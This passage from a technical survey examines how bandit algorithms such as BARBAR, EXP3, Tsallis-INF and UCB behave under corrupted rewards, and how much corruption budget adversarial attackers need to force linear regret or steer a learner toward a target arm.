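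Over at most log₂ T epochs, the cases with little corruption add up to order λ·log T/Δ_i. In the remaining case, the number of plays can quadruple from one epoch to the next, but the weight of old corruption in ρ falls by a factor of eight. The damage from a given epoch's corruption therefore halves each time, and its total is at most a constant times C_s for each arm. Adding up over the arms gives, with probability 1 − δ, a clean regret of order

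K·C∞ + Σ_i (log T/Δ_i)·log(K log T/δ).

The C∞ in this bound is the amount the adversary actually spends, which BARBAR doesn't need to know.

The factor K is a real weakness of BARBAR. Gupta and colleagues give an example with one arm whose reward is always 1 and K − 1 arms whose reward is always 0. Without corruption, BARBAR plays each inferior arm only about λ times per epoch, so a late epoch c lasts N_c ≈ λ·4^(c−1) rounds, nearly all of them on the good arm. The adversary sets the good arm's reward to 0 throughout this epoch, which uses a corruption budget of C∞ = N_c. All arms now look the same, and every estimated gap falls to 2^−c. In the next epoch BARBAR plays each of the K arms λ·4^c times, or about 4C∞ times. The regret in that epoch alone is about 4(K − 1)·C∞, which with 100 arms is nearly 400 units of lost reward per unit of budget.

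### Why EXP3's estimates stay unbiased

BARBAR's average is a form of importance weighting. Dividing an arm's total reward by n_i gives the same result as dividing each observed reward by the probability q and averaging over all N_m rounds. EXP3 applies the same correction one round at a time.

Let ℓ̃_t(i) be arm i's altered loss and p_t(i) the probability that EXP3 plays the arm. Since a committed adversary has already fixed ℓ̃_t(i), the average of EXP3's estimate over the draw is

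p_t(i)·[ℓ̃_t(i)/p_t(i)] + [1 − p_t(i)]·0 = ℓ̃_t(i).

The estimate is therefore unbiased for the altered loss, even for arms that EXP3 seldom plays. On average, each arm's running total of estimates equals the total of that arm's losses in the adversary's table, and EXP3's √(2TK log K) guarantee applies to that table.

Altering rewards changes the learner's total and the best arm's total by at most C∞ each, so clean regret exceeds altered regret by at most 2C∞. EXP3's clean regret is therefore at most √(2TK log K) + 2C∞. For two ads, a million page views and a budget of 1,000, this bound is about 3,700 clicks.

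EXP3 thus avoids the factor K in front of C∞, and it doesn't need to know the budget. Its weakness is the √T term. BARBAR's regret grows more slowly, but with the constants in its proof and no corruption, it would lose about 680,000 clicks in a billion page views, compared with EXP3's guarantee of about 53,000. BARBAR's loss falls below EXP3's guarantee only at around a trillion page views.

### Tsallis-INF

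Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, keep the importance-weighted estimates and change the rule that turns them into probabilities. Instead of using exponential weights, Tsallis-INF gives an arm whose estimated losses add up to L_i the probability

p_t(i) = 4 / [η_t(L_i − x)]², with η_t = 2/√t,

and chooses x so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rule comes from a family of algorithms that use a quantity known as Tsallis entropy to keep the probabilities spread out, and EXP3 belongs to the same family.

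The inverse square produces the right amount of exploration. If the rewards are genuine, an inferior arm's total loss exceeds the best arm's by about Δ_i·t after t rounds, so the formula gives it a probability of about 1/(Δ_i²·t). For ad B, that is 1 in 10,000 at page view 1,000,000. Over all rounds, these probabilities add up to about log T/Δ_i² plays, the same order as UCB. Like BARBAR, Tsallis-INF never drops an arm, but its probabilities change gradually from round to round instead of in epochs.

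The proof combines an upper and a lower bound on the same regret. For any table of losses, the regret of Tsallis-INF is at most of order Σ_t Σ_i √(p_t(i)/t), summed over the inferior arms, plus smaller terms. It is also at least Σ_t Σ_i Δ_i·p_t(i) − 2C∞, because the altered and clean totals are so close. If the learner played inferior arms too often, the lower bound would rise above the upper one. Writing U for Σ_i log T/Δ_i, Zimmert and Seldin deduce that the regret in altered rewards is at most of order

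U + √(U·C∞).

Adding 2C∞ converts this to clean regret. Since √(U·C∞) is never more than the average of U and C∞, the clean regret is of order U + C∞, and C∞ is not multiplied by K. This dependence on C∞ is the best possible, because clean regret must grow at least in proportion to C∞. When the adversary corrupts every round, the same algorithm has regret of at most 4√(KT) + 1, measured in altered rewards.

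Tsallis-INF's regret bound has much smaller constants than BARBAR's. For two ads and a million genuine page views, the bound is about 750 clicks. For a billion page views and a corruption budget of 1,000, it is about 4,900 clean clicks, compared with about 55,000 for EXP3. In Zimmert and Seldin's simulations with mean losses near 0.5, Tsallis-INF clearly outperformed UCB and EXP3 and came slightly behind Thompson sampling. When the means shifted over time but the gaps stayed fixed, UCB and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret in some runs, but Tsallis-INF did not.

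The corruption bound assumes a single best arm before corruption, although Zimmert and Seldin's experiments suggest that only the proof needs this assumption. The bound also applies only to average regret, whereas the bounds for the multi-layer race and BARBAR hold with high probability. Average regret can stay low despite some very bad outcomes if good ones offset them. The altered-reward bound can therefore grow only as √C∞, even though Lykouris and colleagues prove that algorithms with optimal regret on genuine rewards can, with constant probability, suffer regret of order C∞.

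### Fixed epoch lengths and other refinements of BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues left open whether a learner that knows nothing about the corruption could avoid the factor K, but they removed it for a learner that knows the smallest gap, Δ_min. In epoch m, that learner plays the previous epoch's winner 4^m times and every other arm only λ/Δ_min² times, so corruption can't make it spread its plays evenly over all K arms.

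Liu, Li and Li (2021) studied V learners that face the same arms and share information. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) gives the regret of each of these learners as V·C∞ + K·log²T/Δ_min. For a single learner, K no longer multiplies the budget C∞, but it does multiply the logarithmic term, as though every inferior arm had the smallest gap.

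Hu and Chen's algorithm, BARBAT, removes BARBAR's weakness by fixing the length of every epoch in advance. Epoch m lasts about Kλ_m·4^(m−1) rounds, where λ_m is a slowly growing version of λ. Each arm i still gets about λ_m/Δ̂_i² plays, and the remaining plays go to the arm with the best average in the previous epoch. Each epoch is between 4 and 4⅔ times as long as the one before, whatever the adversary does.

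In the example that defeats BARBAR, the adversary exploited a short epoch followed by one about 4K times as long. Under BARBAT, the epoch it wants to corrupt is already K times as long, so blanking out the good arm costs K times as much. The next epoch is only about four times longer, which limits the damage to a constant multiple of the budget. On average, BARBAT's clean regret is of order

C∞ + Σ_i log T·log(KT)/Δ_i + K·log(1/Δ_min)·log(K/Δ_min)/Δ_min.

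The last term comes from giving all the spare plays to one arm, which in early epochs may be the wrong one. This term doesn't grow with T, because an inferior arm can't keep getting the spare plays once the epochs are long enough to reveal its gap, unless the adversary adds more corruption. BARBAT also allows a smaller failure probability in each successive epoch, so it doesn't need to know T in advance.

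Hu and Chen say that BARBAT resolves the open problem. Tsallis-INF had already removed the factor K from average regret, but only when there is a single best arm. According to Hu and Chen, a paper by Jin and colleagues achieved the same bound without that condition. BARBAT differs in achieving this with a simple algorithm of BARBAR's type. It bounds only average regret, though, which is a weaker kind of guarantee than BARBAR's high-probability bound.

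Hu and Chen also argue that BARBAT needs less computation, since Tsallis-INF must solve an optimisation problem in every round. For ordinary bandits the difference is probably small, because Zimmert and Seldin report that a few steps of Newton's method are enough to solve it. The case for BARBAT is stronger when learners work in parallel or receive their data in batches. BARBAT keeps its probabilities fixed for a whole epoch, so several learners can share the work and exchange totals only at the end.

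*Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) claims a bound of order log T + C∞ for SAMBA, another algorithm that does not solve an optimisation problem in each round. This would improve on BARBAT's dependence on T by a factor of log T.

The table compares the main upper bounds for an unknown budget, up to constants and with K treated as fixed inside logarithms.

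| Algorithm | Clean regret | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer race | (K·C∞ + 1)·log²T·Σ 1/Δ_i | high probability |
| BARBAR | K·C∞ + log²T·Σ 1/Δ_i | high probability |
| EXP3 | C∞ + √(TK log K) | average |
| Tsallis-INF | C∞ + log T·Σ 1/Δ_i | average, one best arm |
| BARBAT | C∞ + log²T·Σ 1/Δ_i + a term without T | average |

Researchers now use bounds like that of Tsallis-INF outside ordinary bandits. In *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026) study Markov decision processes, in which each choice also affects the situation the learner faces next. They compare algorithms by the value of U in bounds of the form U + √(U·C∞), where C∞ is defined for losses in each situation. Their adversary must also commit before the learner's random draw.

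## Why does the same randomness fail once the choice is visible?

The guarantees for BARBAR, EXP3 and Tsallis-INF depend on the adversary choosing its changes before the learner draws an arm. If an attacker sees the draw first, the learner's choices are just as random, but that randomness no longer spreads the false rewards evenly over the learner's data.

### Where BARBAR's proof breaks

The proof by Gupta and colleagues requires the terms (Y_t − q)·c_t to have mean zero, which they do when the adversary fixes c_t before the draw. Here Y_t is 1 if the learner draws arm i in round t and 0 otherwise, q = n_i/N_m is the probability of that draw, and c_t is the change to the arm's reward.

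Now suppose the arm's clean reward is always 1 and an attacker sets c_t to −1 when the learner draws the arm and to 0 otherwise. The term (Y_t − q)·c_t is then −(1 − q) with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its mean is −q(1 − q). The nonzero terms all push the estimate in the same direction, and Freedman's inequality, which needs a mean of zero, no longer applies.

BARBAR estimates an arm's mean reward by adding up its observed rewards and dividing by n_i, the expected number of plays. An attacker who sees the learner's choice and uses C_m units of budget on that arm during the epoch can therefore move the estimate by C_m/n_i. In the corruption model, where the adversary doesn't see the choice, the error is about C_m/N_m, which is smaller by a factor of N_m/n_i = 1/q.

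The earlier example of an epoch with 100,000 rounds and a budget of 1,000 shows the difference:

| | Arm drawn with probability 0.99 | Arm drawn with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations of the arm | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Error caused by a committed adversary | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Error caused by an attacker | 0.01 | 1 |

The error is 1, the largest possible, because every observation of the rarely drawn arm is false. BARBAR computes its averages by dividing by the expected number of plays, but dividing by the actual number would give almost the same error, since no average can recover the true mean from 1,000 observations that are all false.

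We can also trace the failure to a different line of the proof. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker's rule is equivalent to a table of planned changes that the adversary completes before the draw. In this example, the table contains −1 for the arm in all N_m rounds. If we read c_t from the table, (Y_t − q)·c_t has mean zero again. But the proof then replaces the sum of planned changes with the adversary's budget, and this step fails because the planned changes add up to N_m while the attacker uses only about n_i.

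### An attack on BARBAR, epoch by epoch

The figures in this example were calculated from BARBAR's published rules, ignoring sampling noise, and do not appear in Gupta and colleagues' paper. The example has two arms, a good one with mean reward 0.9 and a poor one with mean reward 0.5. The attacker changes every reward from the good arm to 0 and leaves the poor arm's rewards unchanged.

In epoch 1 the learner plays each arm λ times and records averages of 0 for the good arm and 0.5 for the poor one. Its cautious estimate of the best mean is 0.5 − 1/16 = 0.4375. The good arm's estimated gap would also be 0.4375, but BARBAR's lower limit raises it to 0.5, so each arm gets 4λ plays in epoch 2. After that, the good arm's estimated gap stays just below 0.5, so it gets slightly more than 4λ plays per epoch. The poor arm now looks better, and its plays quadruple each epoch.

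| Epoch | Plays of good arm | Plays of poor arm | Budget used by attacker | Budget used by committed adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0λ | 1λ | 0.9λ | 1.8λ |
| 2 | 4.0λ | 4λ | 3.6λ | 7.2λ |
| 3 | 4.6λ | 16λ | 4.1λ | 18.5λ |
| 4 | 4.3λ | 64λ | 3.8λ | 61.4λ |
| 5 | 4.1λ | 256λ | 3.7λ | 234λ |
| 10 | 4.0λ | 262,144λ | 3.6λ | 235,900λ |
| All ten | 38.1λ | 349,525λ | 34.3λ | 314,600λ |

Changing a reward from the good arm to 0 uses 0.9 units of corruption on average. An attacker who sees the learner's choice makes this change only when the learner plays that arm, which uses 34.3λ in total. To maintain the same deception, a committed adversary must plan the change in every round, which uses 314,600λ, or about 9,200 times as much. The learner's regret is the same in both cases, at 0.4 for each play of the poor arm, or about 139,800λ in total.

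With a failure probability of 1 per cent, λ is about 11,100 and the ten epochs last 3.9 billion rounds. The attacker uses about 380,000 units of budget, and the learner loses about 1.55 billion units of reward. An eleventh epoch would roughly quadruple the total regret but add only 3.6λ to the budget the attacker uses. The budget used therefore grows roughly as log T, while the regret grows in proportion to T, so BARBAR's guarantee would be false if C replaced C∞.

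BARBAR never drops an arm, which lets a wrongly demoted arm recover in the corruption model. When the attacker can see each choice, the good arm still gets its minimum of 4λ plays in every epoch, but the attacker falsifies all of them. The minimum only determines how much corruption the attacker needs per epoch.

A committed adversary can need less corruption than the table suggests. If it leaves the first eight epochs alone and sets the good arm's reward to 0 only in epoch 9, it uses about 59,000λ of corruption. In epoch 10 the learner then plays the poor arm about 262,000λ times and loses 104,900λ. The adversary still uses about 1,700 times the attacker's total.

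An attacker who waited until epoch 9 would need almost the same 59,000λ of corruption, because by then the learner plays the good arm in nearly every round. The attacker in the example does so well because it starts in epoch 1, before the learner favours the good arm, and from then on keeps the learner from playing it often.

The multi-layer race of Lykouris and colleagues has the same weakness. An attacker who falsifies the best arm's reward every time it appears doesn't need to know which layer is in use. Each layer drops the arm after on the order of log T false results, and there are about log₂T layers, so an attack on all of them uses a budget of at most order log²T.

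### One unit of budget moves EXP3's estimate by 1/p

EXP3 has no epochs, but the same factor appears in its importance weights. Di and Gu explain that these weights multiply any corruption in an observed loss by 1/p, where p is the probability that the learner played that arm.

Suppose EXP3 shows ad A with probability 0.01, and the next visitor would click on it, so its true loss is 0. A committed adversary that plans to delete this click uses one unit of budget whichever ad appears. There is a 1 per cent chance that A appears and its estimated loss rises by 100, so the estimate rises by 1 on average. An attacker that sees the choice can wait until A appears, then use one unit to raise the estimated loss by 100. At the learning rate of 0.0008 used earlier, this lowers A's weight by about 8 per cent, compared with less than 0.2 per cent when both ads are equally likely.

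An attack becomes more effective as it proceeds. In the first round every arm has probability 1/K, so each unit of corruption moves an arm's estimate by K. As the false losses build up, the attacked arm's probability falls, and each additional unit moves its estimate by more.

Di and Gu study linear bandits, where the reward of one arm also carries information about others. In that setting, one unit of corruption can move the estimate of the drawn arm by at most 1/p, and it reaches this limit when the arm shares no information with the others. In an ordinary bandit problem, no arm carries information about any other, so the full factor of 1/p always applies.

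### EXP3 finds the best arm in the wrong table

The table of planned changes also helps explain the failure. Adding the attacker's planned changes to the clean rewards produces a table that EXP3's guarantee covers, so EXP3's regret measured against these planned rewards is still at most √(2TK log K). But the best arm in the planned table may be a poor arm under the clean rewards.

What matters is the cost of converting this guarantee to clean rewards. Two totals change:

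- The learner's own total changes by at most C, because it only ever collects the entries for the arms it plays.
- The best arm's total changes by the sum of all planned changes to that arm, including those for rounds in which the learner played something else. This sum can be as large as C∞.

Clean regret is therefore at most √(2TK log K) + C + C∞. The attack budget limits C but puts no useful limit on C∞.

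Suppose the attacker in the two-ad example deletes every click on A over a million page views. The planned table then has no clicks for A and 400,000 for B. EXP3 is guaranteed to finish within about 1,700 clicks of B's total. Showing A instead of B loses 0.4 clicks in this table, so on average the platform can show A at most about 4,200 times. Half of those showings would have brought a click, so the attacker deletes at most about 2,100 clicks. The platform loses nearly 100,000 real clicks. A committed adversary would use 500,000 units of budget to produce the same table.

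EXP3's low regret lets the attacker succeed with few changes. The better a learner does in the false table, the less often it plays the arm whose entries the attacker has to falsify.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* points out that regret in altered rewards differs from clean regret by at most 2C, but this bound can't be combined with EXP3's guarantee because the two hold for different tables. The 2C bound holds for the table of changes actually made, in which every arm the learner didn't play keeps its clean reward. The entries of that table depend on the learner's draw, so EXP3's guarantee, which holds for the planned table, doesn't cover it. Suppose a visitor would click on A, and the attacker deletes the click if A appears. If EXP3 shows A with probability p, then A's loss in the table of actual changes is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which is p on average.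 EXP3's estimate of that loss is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, which is 1 on average. At p = 0.01, EXP3 overstates A's loss by a factor of 100 on average.

The factor of 1/p in the overstatement is the one Di and Gu describe. Suppose the learner chooses A with probability 0.01 in each of 100 page views, A would get a click every time, and the attacker plans to delete every click. On average, A appears once, the attacker uses one unit, and A's estimated loss rises by 100. Di and Gu's account treats this as one unit multiplied by 1/p, while the other account treats it as 100 false entries in the table, though the attacker used only one unit. In general, a planned change of size c to an arm with probability p uses p·c units on average and moves the estimate by c on average, so each unit moves it by 1/p.

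### What does it cost to mislead EXP3?

We can estimate the budget to within an order of magnitude from the exploration rate and the regret bound. Suppose there are ten arms and a million rounds, one arm has mean 0.9 and the other nine have mean 0.5, and the attacker again changes every reward from the good arm to 0. The estimates below are calculated, not measured.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* gives an upper bound on EXP3's regret of (log K)/η + ηTK/2. A learning rate of about 0.00068 minimizes this bound, at about 6,800. Each play of the good arm adds 0.5 to the regret in the altered table, so EXP3 plays it at most 13,600 times on average. At 0.9 units per play, the attacker needs at most about 12,200 units on average.

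Under the update rule, when the reported loss is 1, an arm's probability falls by at most η·p per round on average. The good arm starts at 0.1, so the learner must play it at least 0.1/η times (about 147) before its probability can approach zero. Those plays use about 130 units. The same paper uses this step to prove a lower bound on attack costs.

The true figure is probably much closer to the lower limit. If the estimates follow their averages, the good arm's weight decays exponentially and the learner plays it about ln(10/9)/(0.5η) ≈ 310 times, which uses 280 units. EXP3 with mixing at a rate of √(K log K/T), or about 0.005, plays the good arm roughly 480 more times, which uses another 430 units. The attacker then needs about 700 units in all, and the learner loses almost 400,000.

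A committed adversary would need 900,000 units of corruption to wipe out the good arm's reward in every round. It could cause the same damage with less, but not much less than 200,000, because EXP3's clean regret is at most √(2TK log K) + 2C∞.

All the estimates of the attacker's budget grow as √T. This agrees with a result for EXP3 proved in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020). According to a review of the paper published by NeurIPS (2020), a budget of order √T is enough to force EXP3 into linear regret.

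Algorithms with lower regret on genuine rewards take even less corruption to mislead. In round t, Tsallis-INF chooses an arm that appears worse by Δ with probability about 1/(Δ²t). If the attacker deletes every click on ad A, the apparent gap is 0.4, and these probabilities add up to about 86 showings in a million page views. The attacker would have to delete only a few dozen clicks, compared with an upper limit of 2,100 for EXP3. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* proves more generally that an attacker who knows the arms' means can mislead learners with logarithmic regret using a total amount of corruption that is also logarithmic in the number of rounds.

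### What random choice can still do

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* calls randomised strategies such as those of EXP3 and BARBAR "invalid" in the attack model. That is right about their guarantees in terms of the budget but too strong about random choice in general, because the same paper later uses EXP3.P, a variant of EXP3, to choose among several copies of an elimination algorithm.

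Random draws still collect data on every arm, and ordinary noise in those data averages out. They also protect against disturbances that don't respond to the learner's choice, such as construction next to a restaurant. A platform may face such disturbances and an attacker at the same time. In linear bandits, Liu and colleagues' elimination algorithm draws its arms at random and has regret of the best possible order against either kind of adversary, provided the learner knows the relevant budget.

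A learner needs randomness even without an attacker if an adversary chooses the clean rewards, as in the rigged casino. With two machines, the casino owner can predict which one a deterministic gambler will play next, set its payout to 0 and set the other's to 1. The gambler wins nothing, while one of the machines pays out in at least half the rounds. Yang and colleagues, and Di and Gu, study adversarial clean rewards with an attacker added. Their algorithms still draw arms at random but change how the learner estimates rewards. Yang and colleagues' algorithm, ExpRb, uses a deliberately biased estimate, and Di and Gu's replaces the factor 1/p with limits that don't depend on which arm the learner draws.

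A simpler defence is to explore more. If EXP3 has mixing rate γ, every arm has probability at least γ/K, so one unit of attack budget can move an estimate by at most K/γ. By the table argument, an attacker with budget C can then plan changes to the best arm that add up to at most KC/γ on average. Exploration adds at most γT to the regret. Apart from small corrections, clean regret is at most

√(2TK log K) + γT + KC/γ + C.

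Setting γ to √(KC/T) makes each of the two middle terms equal to √(KCT), which grows more slowly than T. With ten arms, a million rounds and an attack budget of 100, the mixing rate is about 3 per cent and the bound is about 70,000. The usual mixing rate of 0.5 per cent gives a bound of about 220,000.

The extra exploration sacrifices a lot of reward when there is no attack. In the ten-arm example, a mixing rate of 3 per cent loses about 11,000 units of reward on poor arms, compared with about 1,700 at the usual rate. The learner must also know the attack budget to choose the rate. If it assumes a budget of 100 and the attacker has 10,000, the attacker can falsify all of the roughly 3,200 plays that the good arm is guaranteed.

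## How little must an attacker spend, and what must it know?

BARBAR, EXP3 and Tsallis-INF all fail when an attacker makes the best arm look worse than another. The learner then avoids the best arm, so the attacker seldom has to falsify a reward. The same reasoning applies to any learner that guarantees regret of at most R when nobody interferes, so an attacker with a budget of order R can force linear regret.

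### Why a budget of order R is enough

Suppose the platform's algorithm guarantees regret of at most R over T page views, whatever the click rates of the two ads. Visitors really click on A 50 per cent of the time and on B 40 per cent. The attacker deletes each click on A with probability 0.4, which lowers A's recorded click rate to 30 per cent, and does not alter B's results.

The platform's records now look the same as they would if visitors clicked on A only 30 per cent of the time. In this false world B is the better ad, and each showing of A adds 0.1 to the regret. The algorithm keeps its regret there below R, so it shows A at most 10R times. The attacker deletes an average of 0.2 clicks per showing of A, or at most 2R clicks in total. The platform shows B in at least T − 10R page views and loses 0.1 real clicks each time. Its real regret is therefore linear in T as long as R is small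 compared with T.

In general, let Δ be the true gap between the best arm and its rival, and let ε be the gap by which the best arm appears worse in the false world. The learner plays the best arm at most R/ε times, and each play costs the attacker Δ + ε. The total cost is at most

(Δ + ε)·R/ε = R·(1 + Δ/ε).

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* gives a complete proof for two arms without random noise. One arm always gives a reward of 1/4. The other gives 3/8, but the attacker lowers it to 1/8 each time the learner plays that arm. The learner sees the same rewards as if the better arm's true reward were 1/8, so its regret guarantee of R limits it to 8R plays of that arm. Each play requires the attacker to change the reward by 1/4, so a total change of 2R is enough. The proof requires R to be at most T/16, so that the learner plays the worse arm in at least half of the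 T rounds.

The attacker's budget lasts to the end because the learner has almost stopped pulling the arm by then. The learner never sees a genuine reward from that arm, so it has no evidence of the deception. If the learner's guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, the attack succeeds with the same probability.

### When the argument applies

R must be a guarantee that covers the false world as well as the actual problem. A platform that always shows A has zero regret under the real click rates, and no attacker can harm it because it ignores its records. The argument doesn't apply to this platform because its regret would be linear if A's click rate really were 30 per cent. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* states the result for an algorithm that "achieves regret" R_T without an attack, which is correct only if R_T is a guarantee over a class of problems.

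The learner's guarantee must also cover the false rewards. UCB's guarantee assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, and an attacker that deletes each click with a fixed probability satisfies this assumption. An attacker that adjusts its changes as it goes may violate it, so a proof for such an attack needs extra steps. EXP3's guarantee allows the false rewards to vary from round to round, as long as they don't depend on the learner's current draw.

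Finally, there must be a suitable set of false mean rewards that fits the learner's model. In an ordinary bandit problem, the attacker can change one arm's record without affecting any other. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) shows that such a set may not exist in linear bandits, where the learner models each arm's mean reward as a weighted sum of the arm's known features, with unknown weights shared by all arms. The paper's example has three arms with features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the means are 1, 3 and 1.

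Suppose the attacker wants the learner to play the arm with features (0, 1). The features of the other two arms add up to (0, 4), so under any weights their means add up to four times the target arm's mean. If the target arm keeps its true mean of 1, at least one of the others must have a mean of 2 or more. The attacker would therefore have to alter the target arm's own rewards. Because the learner would be playing that arm in nearly every round, this takes a budget proportional to T. Wang and colleagues prove that in such cases LinUCB, a version of UCB for linear bandits, resists any attack whose budget grows more slowly than T.

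However, this protects the learner only from being steered to that one arm. An attacker can still cause linear regret by promoting the arm with features (−1, 2) instead. The false weights (−1, 0) give the three arms means of 0, −1 and 1, so the promoted arm looks best and keeps its true mean. Each time the learner plays it, the learner loses 2 units of reward compared with the truly best arm.

### Learners with lower regret are cheaper to attack

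The attacker alters rewards only when the learner plays the best arm, and a learner with low regret quickly stops playing an arm that looks bad. A learner that does well on genuine rewards can therefore be attacked with less corruption. The table applies this argument to the two ads over a million page views, using the earlier regret bounds for UCB and EXP3. Its figures are upper limits on the corruption the attacker needs.

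| A's recorded click rate | Deletions per showing of A | UCB: showings of A | UCB: deletions | EXP3: showings of A | EXP3: deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2 | 11,100 | 2,200 | 16,700 | 3,300 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 2,800 | 830 | 8,300 | 2,500 |
| 0% | 0.5 | 690 | 345 | 4,200 | 2,100 |

Over a billion page views, the limits for deleting every click on A rise to about 520 against UCB and 66,000 against EXP3.

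The table also shows that the attacker deletes fewer clicks overall when it deletes a larger share of them. Deleting every click removes more per showing than deleting two in five, but the platform gives up on A much sooner.

A regret guarantee only sets an upper limit on how much corruption an attack needs, so two learners with similar regret can still need different amounts. An ε-greedy learner, for example, plays a random arm with some small probability in each round and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average so far. If the probability of exploring falls in proportion to 1/t, the learner explores about log T times over T rounds. The smallest known attacks on UCB use less corruption than those on ε-greedy, because the attacker can't prevent ε-greedy's random exploration and UCB has none.

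### Attacks that steer the learner to a chosen arm

In published attacks, the attacker usually aims for more than linear regret. It picks a target arm, which may be the worst one, and tries to make the learner play it in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

An attacker that knows all the mean rewards can easily steer the learner to a target arm. The oracle attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* subtracts a fixed amount from the reward each time the learner plays a given non-target arm. If that arm's mean exceeds the target's, the amount is the difference plus a small margin ε. All other arms then appear worse than the target, so a learner with logarithmic regret plays each of them only about log T times in T rounds. The total subtracted is of order log T times the sum of these per-play amounts over the non-target arms. The attacker needs to see which arm the learner played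 but not the reward it drew.

If the attacker instead raised the target's rewards until the target looked best, it would have to change rewards by far more in total. A successful attack makes the learner play the target in nearly every round, and the attacker would have to raise the reward each time.

An attacker who doesn't know the means can subtract the same constant from the rewards of every arm except the target. The paper proves that this works against a learner with logarithmic regret only if the constant exceeds the largest gap between another arm's mean and the target's. For example, if the target is a third ad that visitors click on 10 per cent of the time, subtracting 0.35 would leave A with an apparent mean of 0.15, still ahead of the target. A very large constant would work, but it would change the rewards more than necessary.

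### Attacking without knowing the means

The paper's main attacks avoid this guesswork. The attacker sees each arm the learner plays and its clean reward, and tracks the learner's recorded average for every arm. When an ε-greedy learner plays an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers that reward just enough to bring the arm's recorded average 2β below the target's. Here β is a confidence radius for the target's mean, which shrinks as the learner plays the target more often. If the reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then 2β is about 0.04 after a thousand plays of the target.

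The margin is 2β so that the target keeps its lead even if its average is too high by up to β when the attacker makes its change and too low by up to β later. After the change, the learner plays the target whenever it isn't exploring. The attacker can't stop the learner from exploring, but it can falsify the results of that exploration.

The cost is of order

log T·Σ_i Δ_i + σK·√(log T),

where σ is the noise level and Δ_i is now the amount by which arm i's true mean exceeds the target's, or zero if it doesn't. The attacker must know σ but not the means or the learner's exploration schedule. In a simulation with two arms, a gap of 0.1 and noise of 0.1, the ε-greedy learner played the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 rounds without it. In 1,000 repeated runs of 100,000 rounds each, the average cost grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds,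 and it grew faster for larger gaps.

UCB needs a wider margin because it adds a confidence radius to each average. The attacker therefore lowers each non-target arm's average by a further amount Δ₀. The paper proves that, with high probability, UCB then plays each of these arms at most

2 + 9σ²·log T/Δ₀²

times. For noise of 0.1 and ten million rounds, this is about 147 plays when Δ₀ is 0.1 and about 8 when Δ₀ is 0.5. The total cost also fell as Δ₀ increased in the paper's simulations, for the same reason that deleting all of A's clicks was cheapest in the table above.

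If the attacker knows the horizon T, it can choose Δ₀ of order σ√(log T). The total corruption is then of order Kσ√(log T), plus a term that doesn't grow with T. This is less than the oracle attack needs, even though the oracle attacker knows every mean. Knowing that the learner runs UCB can therefore help an attacker more than knowing the mean rewards.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) shows that the attacker need not know the horizon. The attacker increases its margin each time the learner returns to a non-target arm, so that after n plays of that arm the margin is at least 3σ × 1.1ⁿ. The margin soon exceeds UCB's confidence radius, which grows only as √(log t). By the paper's bound, UCB plays each non-target arm at most 14 times in a million rounds and 16 times in a billion. The total corruption is again of order Kσ√(log T), ignoring the gaps between the arms'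 mean rewards and factors of log log T.

### The least an attacker can pay

Zuo also proves that no attack on UCB can do much better. Consider the last round in which UCB plays the worse of two arms. In that round the better arm's average plus its confidence radius must be lower than the worse arm's. If UCB has played the better arm N times, the attacker must have lowered its average by roughly the gap Δ plus a multiple of σ√(log T / N). Multiplying by N gives a total of roughly

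NΔ + σ√(N log T).

The required budget is smallest when N is 1, so the attacker needs a budget of at least order Δ + σ√(log T). This is also why the best strategy is to make one very large corruption at the start.

That strategy doesn't work on ε-greedy. Its random exploration returns to the better arm about log T times however bad the arm looks, and the genuine rewards from those plays would gradually restore the arm's average. To keep that average below the worse arm's, the attacker must subtract about Δ from the reward on each of these plays. Zuo proves a lower bound of order Δ log T on the total corruption, which the existing attack matches. Random exploration therefore increases the corruption an attack needs but doesn't prevent the attack, and the paper concludes that UCB may be the most easily exploited of the popular algorithms.

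### How much must the attacker know about the algorithm?

An attacker doesn't have to know which algorithm the learner uses, although an attack tailored to UCB may not work on another learner. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, give an attack that adapts to the rewards it observes and works without knowledge of the arms' mean rewards or the learner's algorithm. It forces linear regret, while the total change it makes to the rewards grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. They describe it as the first proof that no good bandit algorithm can withstand this kind of attack, though an attacker that can't change the rewards by as much as the attack requires may still fail.

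An attacker doesn't need to know the arms' mean rewards in advance, because it sees the clean rewards of every arm the learner plays. It can use these rewards to estimate the gaps between the means, then subtract a cautious overestimate.

The table compares the attacks. Those against UCB and ε-greedy assume that the attacker knows which algorithm the learner runs. "Log-regret" means any learner with logarithmic regret.

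| Attack | Learner | Other knowledge needed | Order of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | log-regret | all means | log T × amounts subtracted |
| Constant subtraction | log-regret | upper limit on the gaps | log T × the constant |
| Lowered averages | ε-greedy | noise level | log T·ΣΔ_i + σK√(log T) |
| Lowered averages, fixed margin | UCB | noise level | log T·(ΣΔ_i + σK) |
| The same with a larger margin | UCB | noise level, horizon | σK√(log T) + ΣΔ_i |
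| Growing margin | UCB | noise level | σK√(log T) + ΣΔ_i |
| Adaptive | any log-regret | neither means nor algorithm | log T |

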